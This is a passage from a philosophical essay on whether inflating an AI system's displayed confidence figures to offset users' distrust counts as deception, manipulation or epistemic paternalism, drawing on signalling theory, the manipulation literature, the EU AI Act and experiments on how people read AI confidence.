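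A developer who displays 80% to users who subtract ten points is in the same position as Kartik's truthful sender. But Kartik's receiver adjusts because senders inflate their claims. The users in the example were subtracting ten points when the AI's figures were accurate, and their habit became correct only when the developer changed the figures to fit it.

Inflation also makes numbers less informative near the top of the scale. In Kartik's model no number is higher than 1, so senders with high numbers bunch together on the highest messages. A developer who added ten points to everything would have to show both 91% and 99% as "100%". Users could then no longer distinguish an answer with a 9% chance of being wrong from one with a 1% chance, whatever they took "100%" to mean.

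### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define a language model as calibrated for a particular reader if the forecasts that reader makes after reading its text are calibrated. The percentages in the text don't have to be calibrated themselves. So for users who subtract ten points from the model's stated confidence, the developer's 90% counts as calibrated and the honest 80% doesn't.

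To train a model, they first had it write many paragraphs on the same topic. A commercial language model summarised these, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. An answer that appeared in 90% of the paragraphs would get a confidence of about 90%. They then fine-tuned the original model to write like the summaries.

The second step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The main part of the model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer. A probability of 80% contributed −0.22 to the reward, and 40% contributed −0.92. This is the cross-entropy loss that Vodrahalli and colleagues used, with the sign reversed, so it too favours accurate beliefs.

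Band and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B, a small model now several generations old, using trivia questions. Readers' forecasts were significantly better calibrated with the resulting model than with a version trained only to get facts right, and they were at least as accurate. This held for human and simulated readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions that the training hadn't covered. The calibration error was comparable to GPT-4's, even though the small model got many more facts wrong.

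None of this shows that the model learned to inflate its confidence. Band and colleagues regarded reading as a fairly simple task, possibly as easy as picking out the percentages in the text, and they told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answers. If readers take "75%" to mean 75%, text that produces calibrated forecasts is also calibrated in the ordinary sense. But if the simulated reader had subtracted ten points from every figure, the same reward would have favoured adding ten points.

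The 2026 papers on faithful calibration instead compare a model's wording with its internal confidence, regardless of how readers interpret the wording. The inflated display fails this standard, even though it meets Band and colleagues' standard for users who discount it.

### The public meaning of a percentage

"90%" already has a meaning, unlike a green dot, which has none until someone gives it one. If an answer is 90% likely to be right, it is 10% likely to be wrong, and about 100 of every 1,000 such answers will be wrong. People rely on these facts when they calculate with percentages.

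Suppose a company plans to use 1,000 answers marked "90%". It budgets for 100 corrections but has to make 200. The employee who calculated the budget may well have felt only about 80% sure of each answer, because people can discount a number when they judge a single case and still take it at face value in arithmetic. If a number means what its readers take it to mean, then "90%" meant two different things to that employee.

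A developer could design a consistent private scale, but not by subtracting ten points from every stated number. A "90% chance of being right" would then mean 80%, but a "10% chance of being wrong" would mean 0% instead of 20%. The curve that Vodrahalli and colleagues used avoids this problem by treating the two possible answers symmetrically. Users would still need to know the scale before they could calculate with its numbers.

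The public meaning of "90%" also matters for whether the developer lied. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false, regardless of how the receiver interprets it. On his account, deception depends on the beliefs the message produces. He shows that when messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, any informative exchange could also be carried out through lies. If the wife in Skyrms and Barrett's example always said "rain" when it was sunny and "sunshine" when it was raining, and her husband knew this, he would still bring his umbrella on the right days. So "90%" can be false even if users learn something true from it.

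### Discounting a claim and understanding it

Taking "90%" to *mean* 80% is different from taking it to mean 90% and not quite believing it. The trusting user in the running example does the second. If asked what the AI was claiming, this user would say it claimed to be 90% sure, and add that these systems are always a bit too confident.

A speaker's words don't usually change their meaning because the listener has doubts. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) describes a double bluff. I know that you distrust me, so I tell you truthfully that a road is very dangerous, and you conclude that it is safe. If my words meant what you concluded from them, I would have lied to you by saying that the road was safe, but in a double bluff I deceive you by telling the truth.

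Skyrms and Barrett reach a similar conclusion within signalling theory. They consider villagers who have become a little blasé about shouts of "wolf!" and a car buyer who is slightly suspicious even of a mechanic who has always been honest with him. These listeners respond more weakly than they would if communication worked perfectly. Skyrms and Barrett suggest taking a signal's meaning from the perfect case that actual behaviour approximates, so "wolf" still means wolf. By the same reasoning, users who treat an honest "80%" as 70% don't change the meaning of "80%", or of "90%" by how they respond to it.

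A defender could reply that errors sometimes become conventions. If the developer keeps displaying 90% for answers that are right 80% of the time, and users keep seeing whether the answers were right, they may eventually learn what the number means on this system. This is possible, but the experiments gave participants little chance to learn it. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants got no feedback, and Nizri and colleagues' participants got it for only 20 cases. Even if all 20 had been marked "90%", 80% accuracy would have produced only about two more wrong answers than 90% accuracy.

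### Mimicry and routine lies

Another objection is that the view excuses too much. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a speaker who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. Either the speaker is lying one time in five, or "dog" means "80% likely to be a dog and 20% likely to be a tree". If a signal's meaning is just how it should change a listener's probabilities, the second reading is right and the speaker never lies.

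The post applies this to the fireflies that imitate another species' mating signal. Once males have adapted to the mimicry, a male that sees a flash correctly learns that a mate or a predator is nearby, even if he is about to be eaten. The post compares this to a company executive who wondered whether a lie is still a lie if everyone knows that the company lies.

A commenter replies that listeners can expect lies and still be deceived by them. Suppose 98% of people always tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, and the other 2% are evil and lie. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. You know about the liars, so you correctly conclude that there is a 96% chance he is good. If he is one of the liars, he has deceived you about whether he is good.

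The same thing can happen with confidence displays. Suppose that of ten equally used systems that display "90%", nine are right 90% of the time and one, which inflates its figure, is right only 80% of the time. Users who know this but can't tell the systems apart should be 89% confident in an answer. Allowing for the exaggeration in this way makes them right on average, but it still leaves those using the inflated system nine points too confident.

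Fallis and Lewis changed their minds about the fireflies but still accepted that the male learns a truth. To explain how the mimic deceives him, they appeal to the signal's propositional content, meaning what it represents as true of the world.

Skyrms and Barrett take a signal's meaning from situations in which the sender and receiver want the same thing. They argue that if the meaning were simply the information the signal carries, no signal could ever be false. Mating fireflies both gain when the flash is honest, so it means "I am a female ready to mate", even when a predator uses it. For the same reason, vendors of fake handbags don't change the meaning of "Louis Vuitton", even if they account for most uses of the name.

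Most people who use percentages to inform each other use "90%" for things that happen about 90% of the time. On Skyrms and Barrett's account, this usage gives the number its content, so the inflated display is false. But the developer has a better reply than the predator, because the developer and the users both want the users to rely on answers to the right degree. Their exchanges are therefore also a situation of common interest. If they settled into a stable pattern, Skyrms and Barrett's method could imply that "90%" means 80% on that system. Which meaning counts depends on whether users treat the display as its own code or as an ordinary percentage.

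Artiga and Paternotte define a deceptive signal as one that copies something else in order to put the receiver in the same state that the original would have caused, but with false content. The developer's "90%" copies an honest "90%", which would make trusting users 80% confident in the answer and convince them that the system had computed 90%. The copy produces the same two beliefs, but now the first is accurate and the second is false. So if the display's purpose includes producing the second belief, it is deceptive about the system's estimate but not about the answer.

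The number's meaning could also depend on how common inflation is. Skyrms and Barrett simulated a sender and receiver who had learned a reliable alarm call, then gave the sender chances to profit from a false alarm, as some capuchin monkeys do to steal bananas. When these chances came in about a quarter of the rounds, the sender typically learned to lie and the call kept its meaning, but when they came much more often, the lies eventually undermined that meaning. Similarly, if only a few developers inflate their figures, they are exploiting the ordinary meaning of "90%", but that meaning may not last if nearly all developers do it.

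### When readers share the scale

The view is right about a display if its users know that answers marked "90%" on this system are right 80% of the time, and the developer is relying on that knowledge, not on their distrust. A user who knows this doesn't think the system computed 90%, and so doesn't hold the false belief in the bottom row of the opening table. Users could learn the scale from the developer's open labelling or from long experience with reliable feedback.

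Asking users how many of 100 answers marked "90%" they expect to be right wouldn't show whether they know the scale, because users who know it and users who merely distrust the AI would both say 80. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would have to ask what users think the system's own estimate is. Those who know the scale would say 80%, while those who discount the AI's claim would say 90%. Without that data, the experiments give no reason to think that participants shared a scale with the developer.

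If users knew the scale was stretched, there would also be much less reason to stretch it. Users who know the system well enough to read "90%" as 80% could presumably learn to read "80%" as 80%. The exception would be people who know what 80% means but still act as if it were lower, as prospect theory predicts. A stretched scale might help them even if they knew about it, or they might convert each figure back to the real one and underweight it as before.

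## The view that the adjustment is manipulation or paternalism, whether or not it deceives

Suppose a second developer has the same AI and the same distrustful users. This developer leaves the display at 80% but prints it in a soothing green, after finding that the colour raises users' confidence in the answer from 70% to 80%. The number is true, and nobody forms a false belief about what the system computed, yet users end up as confident as the inflated 90% would have made them. An objection that applies to both developers must therefore be about something other than a false number.

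Apart from deception, the usual objections to the adjustment are that it is manipulation or paternalism. Manipulation is, very roughly, influencing people by some means other than force or good reasons, and paternalism is interfering with people for their own good. A critic who objects on these grounds thinks the developer steered users instead of informing them. The critic can still grant that users' beliefs about the answer became more accurate, and even that readers take "90%" to mean 80%.

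### How manipulation and deception are related

Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that people can intentionally cause false beliefs without deceiving anyone. In one example, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because it knows that people associate blue with calm. Customers then falsely believe that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, which are otherwise identical. Cohen thinks the company has manipulated its customers without deceiving them, because a pill has to have some colour and colours aren't true or false. He takes the same view of a shopkeeper who describes a 3% surcharge for credit cards as a discount for cash, knowing that people will wrongly conclude that his shop is cheaper.

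Cohen argues that deception gives false information to a person's judgement, while manipulation makes the judgement itself work badly. He therefore counts something as deception only if it communicates a falsehood and the falsehood directly causes the false belief. The green 80% communicates nothing false, so it can't be deception on this account. If "90%" has its ordinary meaning, the inflated display communicates a falsehood and seems to deceive the trusting user about the AI's estimate.

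But Cohen makes an exception that fits the developer well. In his example, someone has lived through events so improbable that nobody would believe an accurate account, so they change a few details to get listeners to believe the overall story, which is true. Cohen thinks this isn't deception if the speaker knows that the real details would leave listeners with a false belief about the whole, and rightly judges that they care about the whole and not the details. He also mentions an official who took the minutes of the British War Cabinet and had to rewrite rambling discussions into what the ministers had meant. One general, for example, often said China when he meant Russia.

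The developer knows that the true figure would leave users with a less accurate belief about the answer. Most users probably care more about the answer than about what the system computed, though someone comparing two AI systems may care about both. The bigger obstacle to applying Cohen's exception is that it covers only speakers who can't avoid causing a false belief of some kind. The developer could tell users that answers marked 80% have been right 80% of the time, and let them check. Unless that explanation fails, the developer is not in the position of the person with the unbelievable story.

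Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville replied to Cohen in 2019 that he had drawn the boundary between manipulation and deception in the wrong place. People often have to act when they are unsure what is true, and a deceiver can exploit their uncertainty without adding a false premise to their reasoning. A manipulator can also use someone's reasoning without interfering with it. Krstić and Saville concluded that deception is manipulation that is purposeful and covert. If they are right, a secret adjustment can't be manipulative without also being deceptive, so a critic who shows that giving users the unannounced 90% manipulates them has also shown that it deceives them. The same would be true of showing them the 80% in green, if they don't realise why it is green.

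Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that deception and manipulation only partly overlap. A grumpy man on a street corner knows the way to the market but tells a passer-by "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Cohen thinks this lie isn't manipulation, because the man gives no thought to how the passer-by's mind works. In another example, Nicole needs a shelf and asks her neighbour Isaac to make it, because he has had a stroke and feels worthless. Isaac thinks she wants help, but her real aim is to help him. Cohen calls this benevolent manipulation but not deception, because Nicole did need a shelf and neighbours don't owe each other an account of their motives.

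The comparison with Nicole flatters the developer. Both hide a kind intention, but Nicole said nothing false about the shelf. Cohen accepts that withholding information can be deceptive where there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. A user who looks at a figure labelled "confidence" plausibly expects it to be the system's own confidence.

Defenders of the traditional definition of deception reject Cohen's division. They think intentionally causing a false belief is enough for deception, whether the cause is misleading evidence or muddled reasoning. The two causes are hard to separate in the inflated display, which gives users a false figure and also depends on their mistaken habit of subtracting ten points.

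This dispute matters mainly because Cohen draws a moral conclusion from it. He thinks deception always needs a justification, while manipulation often doesn't, because people have a duty not to communicate falsehoods but at most a weaker duty to make sure that others reason well. By that standard, the developer who used green behaved better than the one who changed the number. Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, disagrees. He thinks non-deceptive manipulation is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online, and he finds it hard to accept that a lot of what happens there is morally better than old-fashioned deception, as Cohen's view would imply. He replaces Cohen's definition with one based on evidence, which doesn't imply that deception is worse than other manipulation. A developer who switches from false numbers to manipulative colours may therefore have made very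 little moral improvement.

### Does the developer lead users astray?

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulation to adjusting someone's psychological levers, which are belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, for instance, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from what the manipulator takes to be its ideal setting. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him supposed evidence of Desdemona's infidelity that Iago knows proves nothing. But if you describe starving children vividly so that a friend will give their suffering the weight you think it deserves, Noggle calls this counselling, because you are trying to move the friend's emotions towards the ideal.

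The developer thinks that the ideal credence in the answer is 80%, and the display brings users to that level. So the developer is counselling them about the answer. But the display makes a trusting user's belief about the AI's estimate less accurate. The developer knows that the system didn't compute 90%, and Noggle treats lying as a kind of manipulation.

In a footnote, Noggle discusses a case with nearly this structure, in which A manipulates B into a non-ideal state to move B from there to an ideal one that B couldn't reach otherwise. Noggle regards this as manipulation but thinks it may be permissible, depending partly on how important the final state is and how far the intermediate one falls short. Ten points of accuracy matter little if the question is when a restaurant closes, and perhaps a great deal if it is whether a lump is malignant. But the developer never moves the user out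 of the intermediate state, since the user goes on believing that the system computed 90%.

It also matters whether an ideal belief must have good grounds or only be accurate. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines that Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden, which the example assumes is the right choice. The only information Bart is willing to accept favours Trump, so Kelly appeals to his enthusiasm for donkeys, the Democrats' emblem. Bart reaches the right conclusion for a silly reason. Klenk thinks Noggle's account counts this as manipulation if Kelly believes that people should have good grounds for their beliefs, but he is unsure whether it really is manipulation.

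The trusting user also reaches 80% on bad grounds, by inferring it from the false premises that the system computed 90% and that it is ten points overconfident. On Noggle's account, a developer who ships this display is therefore manipulating the user's belief about the answer if they care about good grounds as well as accuracy, but not if they care only about accuracy.

### Does the developer care about giving reasons?

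Klenk thinks it is a mistake to define manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do. He describes a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food to get pupils to choose healthier things. The manager isn't trying to make anyone's beliefs or desires worse. Klenk still regards this as manipulation, because the manager chose the arrangement for its effect on what pupils eat, not to help them see why they should eat it.

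On his account, manipulation is a form of negligence. An influencer avoids it only if the method reveals reasons to the other person and the influencer would have chosen a different method if it hadn't. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what the reasons support *because* they recognise those reasons.

The reason to be 80% confident in one of the AI's answers is that such answers are right 80% of the time. The inflated display doesn't help users recognise this, and if the developer cared only about where users' credences ended up, that failure would not have led them to choose another method. Vodrahalli and colleagues' procedure, for example, would have accepted whichever curve had the lowest predicted loss, regardless of how users came to respond to it as they did.

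Higher numbers on the inflated display still go with more reliable answers, so the display does give users a reason to trust some answers more than others, as a defender could point out. But the calibrated figures rank the answers just as well, so the added ten points contribute nothing to that reason.

Klenk's standard is demanding. In another of his examples, a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting it, and Klenk counts this as manipulation too. By the same reasoning, a company that displays a perfectly calibrated 80% only because customers like percentages is manipulating them. But he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Lovers manipulate each other harmlessly, and parents often get small children to do things without explaining why. Manipulation becomes less acceptable as the person being manipulated becomes more able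 to respond to reasons, and adult users of an AI system can presumably understand how often it is right.

### Does secrecy make it manipulation?

On another account, manipulation is hidden influence. Cohen discusses a version from Radim Bělohrad, who thinks that manipulators always conceal their true intentions. By this standard, an unannounced 90% is manipulative, and so is an unannounced choice of green. A note explaining the adjustment and the reason for it would remove the objection in either case.

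Cohen disagrees, because some manipulation is open. A mother reminds her grown daughter how hard it was to bring her up, to make her feel guilty about a trivial decision that is the daughter's alone to make. The daughter sees what her mother is doing and gives in anyway. Cohen also points to "open-label" placebos, which seem to help some patients even though their doctors have told them what the pills are. A confidence display could work the same way. Some users might know that the developer had inflated the figure and still feel surer of an answer when they see a high number next to it.

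Concealing an intention isn't enough for manipulation either. A customer who doesn't tell a shopkeeper why she is buying something hasn't manipulated him. Developers recalibrate networks without telling anyone, and hardly anybody would call that manipulation. So a defender of the covertness account has to say which hidden facts make an influence manipulative.

One answer is that a hidden fact matters if people would respond differently on learning it. *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024) proposes a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is, and the philosopher Sissela Bok's publicity test is whether one could defend a practice in public. Most users probably wouldn't care if they learned about recalibration, but users might well become more distrustful if they learned that the developer had raised the figures to offset their distrust.

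The three accounts give different verdicts on some simple variations of the example:

| Display | Noggle | Klenk | Covertness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, unannounced | Manipulative about the AI's estimate, but not about the answer | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| 80% in green, unannounced | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| 90%, with a note explaining the adjustment | Not manipulative | Not manipulative, if the developer wants users to understand | Not manipulative |
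| Plain 80%, shown only because it sells | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Depends on whether a hidden motive is enough |

(The Noggle column assumes a trusting user and a developer who thinks accuracy is the only ideal for belief.)

The three accounts differ because Noggle looks at what the developer meant users to believe, Klenk at why the developer chose that way of influencing them, and the covertness account at how much users could see. On all three, there is something manipulative about the unannounced 90%, but on Noggle's the only fault is the false belief about the AI's estimate, which people who call the display deceptive already object to. A critic who wants an objection that doesn't depend on deception needs something like Klenk's account or the covertness account, and must then accept what it implies about the other rows. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a reassuring colour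 or a calibrated figure that helps sales will find Klenk's account too strict.

### Epistemic paternalism

Paternalism needn't be manipulative, since a parent can confiscate a phone openly. The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote in 1991 about "epistemic paternalism", meaning interference that aims to improve people's beliefs rather than their health or finances. In one of his examples, judges sometimes keep a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury because jurors are likely to give them too much weight.

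Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book. He describes it as interfering with someone's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. The adjustment in the running example seems to meet all three conditions.

The adjustment interferes with the user's inquiry because it cancels part of their reasoning. The user is trying to work out how far to trust an answer, and takes ten points off whatever the AI claims. The developer adds ten points so that this makes no difference. If the user became more sceptical and took off fifteen, the developer would add fifteen under the same policy. The interference is mild, since the user can still check the answer or ignore the AI, but it targets the user's own judgement about how much to trust the AI.

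The developer also makes the adjustment without consulting anyone. That would change if users could choose between raw figures and figures adjusted for how people usually read them. A user who switched the adjustment on would be more like someone who sets their own watch five minutes fast than someone subject to paternalism.

Developers adjust confidence for different purposes. In the running example, the purpose is to improve people's beliefs, as it was for Vodrahalli and colleagues. Nizri and colleagues aimed instead to make people's actions follow the system's predictions. A company that inflates its figures so that customers will rely more on its product isn't being paternalistic, and it can't excuse the inflation as being for the customers' own good.

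Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij think that epistemic paternalism is sometimes justified, so calling the adjustment paternalistic doesn't settle whether the developer did wrong. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people can't be relied on to correct their own biases, partly because they tend to underestimate them. This fits the discounting user fairly well, because someone who never finds out which answers were right can't tell that the AI was well calibrated.

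But the courtroom precedent gives the developer only limited support. The rules of evidence are public, and jurors can know that judges keep some things from them. Jurors also decide someone else's fate, whereas users often make decisions about their own affairs. Most importantly, the judge leaves evidence out but doesn't alter what remains. A closer parallel would be a judge who, because jurors tend to distrust experts, told them that an expert witness had been right in 90% of past cases when the real figure was 80%. Few people would accept a rule of evidence that allowed this, even if it led to more accurate verdicts.

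### Autonomy and the lack of a neutral display

Many people would say that users are entitled to decide how much to trust a machine, even if they decide badly. Taking ten points off may even be a sensible habit. Noggle thinks manipulation is wrong because it disrespects someone's rational agency and so treats them as less than a person. Klenk similarly describes manipulators as treating people like automatons that sometimes happen to "run on" reasons.

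This criticism rather literally describes the first experiment, in which Vodrahalli and colleagues represented the user as a pair of small neural networks. But predicting how people will react isn't disrespectful in itself. A good teacher also predicts which explanations will confuse her pupils, so that she can find one they will understand. The developer, however, looks for a number that works whether or not users understand it.

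The usual reply is that every display influences its reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Even a plain nutrition label may lead people to think more about health and less about taste. Cohen points out that a drug company couldn't escape the problem by disclosing everything, because it would have to explain the possible effects of the pill's colour, size and name, the design of the box and the wording of the leaflet, which would be absurdly tedious. The developer who displays 80% also knows that users will believe 70%. On this view, if both displays have predictable effects, the developer shouldn't have to choose the one with the worse effect.

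This reply shows that influencing people in predictable ways can't be wrong in itself. It is convincing for choices such as what colour to make the figure, or whether to write "80% likely to be right" or "20% likely to be wrong", because the options are equally true and the developer has to pick one. It is much less convincing for the choice of number. A pill has no true colour, but the system did compute a particular figure, and the developer has a reason to display it that doesn't depend on how users will react.

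The developer can also choose among true displays. "Answers like this one have been right 8 times in 10" or a record of the last hundred answers might bring users closer to 80% than a bare percentage does. Neither experiment tested telling participants how often the advice had been right at each level of confidence. If such a display worked as well as the inflated one, users would have equally accurate beliefs and could see why they should be that confident.

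### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems, but it probably wouldn't prohibit a beneficial adjustment. It covers systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also cause people to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

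The inflated display could meet some of these conditions. Whether its technique is manipulative or deceptive is in dispute, but it can change decisions, such as whether a user double-checks an answer. It is hard to say that the display appreciably impairs users' ability to make an informed decision when it leaves them better informed about the answer, although a regulator might reply that it hides the system's real estimate from them.

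A beneficial adjustment would also normally cause no significant harm. That doesn't make it acceptable, since many harmless lies are legal but still wrong. The harm also depends on what people use the system for. If the answers are drug doses, one in five is wrong, and a nurse doesn't check them because of the inflated confidence figure, significant harm is reasonably likely, even if the nurse's beliefs are more accurate on average.

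## Whether the adjustment makes each user's belief more accurate

Nobody has measured whether the nurse's beliefs would be more accurate; the running example assumes it. The claim that the display deceives nobody depends on this assumption, and so does the defense of the display as effective paternalism. Most critics have accepted the assumption and objected to something else. If it is wrong, they have conceded too much, because the display then gives users a false belief about the answer as well as about the AI.

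### Believing 70%, or acting as if it were 70%

Suppose an AI displays 80% confidence in an answer, and Rosa and Tom both double-check it. Rosa checks because she believes the answer is only 70% likely to be right. Tom believes it is 80% likely to be right, but he is cautious and treats an 80% chance the way a less cautious person would treat a 70% chance. The developer changes the display to 90%, and both stop checking.

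The developer can't tell Rosa and Tom apart by watching what they do. Rosa now believes 80%, which is correct, but the developer has corrected Tom's action by making him believe 90%, which is ten points too high. Rosa's expected Brier score improves from 0.17 to 0.16, while Tom's worsens from 0.16 to 0.17. By Krauss's measure, the expected damage to Tom is 0.01, so the defence that the adjustment improves users' beliefs about the answer fails for him.

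Prospect theory describes people like Tom. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) presents it as a theory of choice in which "decision weights" replace probabilities. The paper discusses only gambles with objective or standard probabilities, such as a stated 80% chance of winning a prize, so a low weight needn't mean that someone doubts the odds.

The curve in the second inflation experiment makes much more sense as a description of the weight people give a probability when they choose. Nizri and colleagues call its output the "perceived" probability, but the curve can't describe beliefs, because the weights it gives to an event and to the opposite event don't always add up to 1. At the setting for Americans, it gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.68 and a 20% chance a weight of 0.26. If these were beliefs, a person who heard an 80% forecast of rain would think rain was 68% likely and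 no rain 26% likely, which adds up to only 94%. The curve also gives each side of a fair coin a weight of 0.46, for a total of 0.92.

However, belief and weight may not be entirely separate. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, argues that it is too simplistic to assume people judge how likely an event is independently of how they value its outcomes. If Tom would lose his job over a wrong answer, he might sincerely say that the answer is only 70% likely to be right. That would make him harder to distinguish from Rosa in practice, but a developer would still need to ask him what he believes.

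Some evidence suggests that Rosa's kind of discounting exists. For example, people who give too little weight to an adviser's estimate of a distance are revising an estimate, not choosing a gamble. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) also measured beliefs directly. In the study, 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and said how likely it was that each person was over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The payment rule rewarded truthful reporting, as the Brier score does. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, beliefs moved an average of seven percentage points towards the AI's recommendation.

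A shift of seven points may or may not be too small, because the AI gave no percentage and half the participants knew nothing about its accuracy, so there was no single correct shift. Kovach and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists who, when stating their beliefs about X-rays, gave the AI's advice less weight than its information deserved. That study is closer to Rosa's case, and its participants were experts.

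So people sometimes discount advice in their beliefs as well as their actions. But no experiment has found that they turn a displayed 80% into a belief of 70%. The 70% figure is inferred from a curve that describes people's choices, not their beliefs.

### How large a correction, and in which direction?

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) comes closest to measuring how people convert a displayed percentage into an opinion of the AI's answer. Its 200 participants each completed 50 trials. On each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second and saw which colour the AI picked as having the most dots, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They then judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out if it was. Each right judgement earned them one cent.

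The dots were only a cover story. The two colours had equal numbers, so nobody could do better than chance except by learning what the AI's confidence was worth. The AI was "right" on half the trials. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups, which differed in how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy:

| Group | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong |
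|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% |

To describe how people read these figures, Li and Steyvers used a straight line in log-odds:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c)).

Here c is the displayed confidence and v is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right. The intercept b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers v regardless of c. The slope w measures how strongly the participant responds to differences in c. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts every displayed confidence as given.

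At the start of the experiment, the average participant had b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, meaning they were trusting but not very responsive to the stated confidence. They would give an answer marked 50% about a 65% chance of being correct, which is too high, and an answer marked 95% about a 93% chance, which is slightly too low.

Solving the equation for the display gives the figure that would produce a given belief. A belief of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so the display needs log-odds of (1.39 − 0.60)/0.69 = 1.14, which is 76%. A belief of 90% requires (2.20 − 0.60)/0.69 = 2.31, which is 91%. The display and the belief are equal at log-odds of 0.60/(1 − 0.69) = 1.94, or about 87%. To make users' beliefs accurate, a developer would have to inflate figures above 87% and deflate those below it.

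The prospect-theory curve gives very different instructions:

| Figure the developer wants users to go by | Display implied by Li and Steyvers' average starting values | Display implied by the prospect-theory curve |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 70% |
| 70% | 59% | 82% |
| 80% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 91% | 97% |

For an answer that is 80% likely to be right, the curve gives a display of 91%. Based on the averages from the dots experiment, users who saw 91% would believe 90%. They would believe 89% if shown the running example's 90%, and 83% if shown an honest 80%. Inflation would then worsen their expected Brier score by about 0.008, nearly as much as it was supposed to improve it.

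The two columns differ partly because the curve is meant to correct how people act, while the log-odds line is meant to correct how likely they think the AI is to be right. Both columns could be correct for Tom, who might believe roughly what he sees and still act too cautiously on it.

There is also good reason not to rely on the 87% figure, because Li and Steyvers never asked participants for a probability. They inferred v from judgements of "Correct" and "Wrong", assuming that someone who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right says "Correct" 80% of the time. But a participant who wants to earn as much as possible should say "Correct" every time they think the chance is above 50%. Under the model, that participant would appear nearly certain of answers they thought were only 60% likely to be right.

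The slope also varies widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 1.8 around its average of 0.69. This is probably because a few early guesses reveal little about what someone believed. Taken literally, the spread would mean that about a third of participants began by treating higher confidence as a sign that the AI was *less* likely to be right. The task was also unusual in leaving participants with no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. A user who has already settled on another answer may give the AI's confidence much less credit.

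The calculation is still a reason not to assume that inflating the stated confidence helps. For an answer that is 80% likely to be right, one reasonable method would raise the figure and another would lower it.

### Too much trust in chatbots, too little in accusations

Research on language models also suggests that the correction may need to go downwards. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a model's answer and explanation, but not the internal confidence they had extracted from the model, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants generally overestimated this likelihood. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

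They were also poor at recognising which answers were right. They gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

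The questions may have exaggerated the over-trust. Steyvers and colleagues chose them to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who correctly judged how well a chatbot does on ordinary questions, and expected the same here, would have overestimated it. They also weren't shown the model's confidence as a percentage, so the finding doesn't show how they would have interpreted one.

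If chatbot users think an answer with an 80% chance of being right has a 90% chance, a developer who wants to correct their beliefs would have to make the chatbot sound less sure than it is. The argument from accuracy supports understating confidence as strongly as overstating it. It would be suspicious if a company defended its adjustments as improving accuracy but only ever raised the figures.

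In a second part of the experiment, other participants saw explanations that opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The researchers then selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, participants' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace the model's answer when they thought it was likely to be wrong.

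Beliefs can therefore improve without the answers improving, and it seems answers can also improve without beliefs improving. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles, then showed them an AI's answer, then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%, but their average confidence hardly changed, from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. The explanation raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy. This makes it unsafe to infer better beliefs from the better answers in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments.

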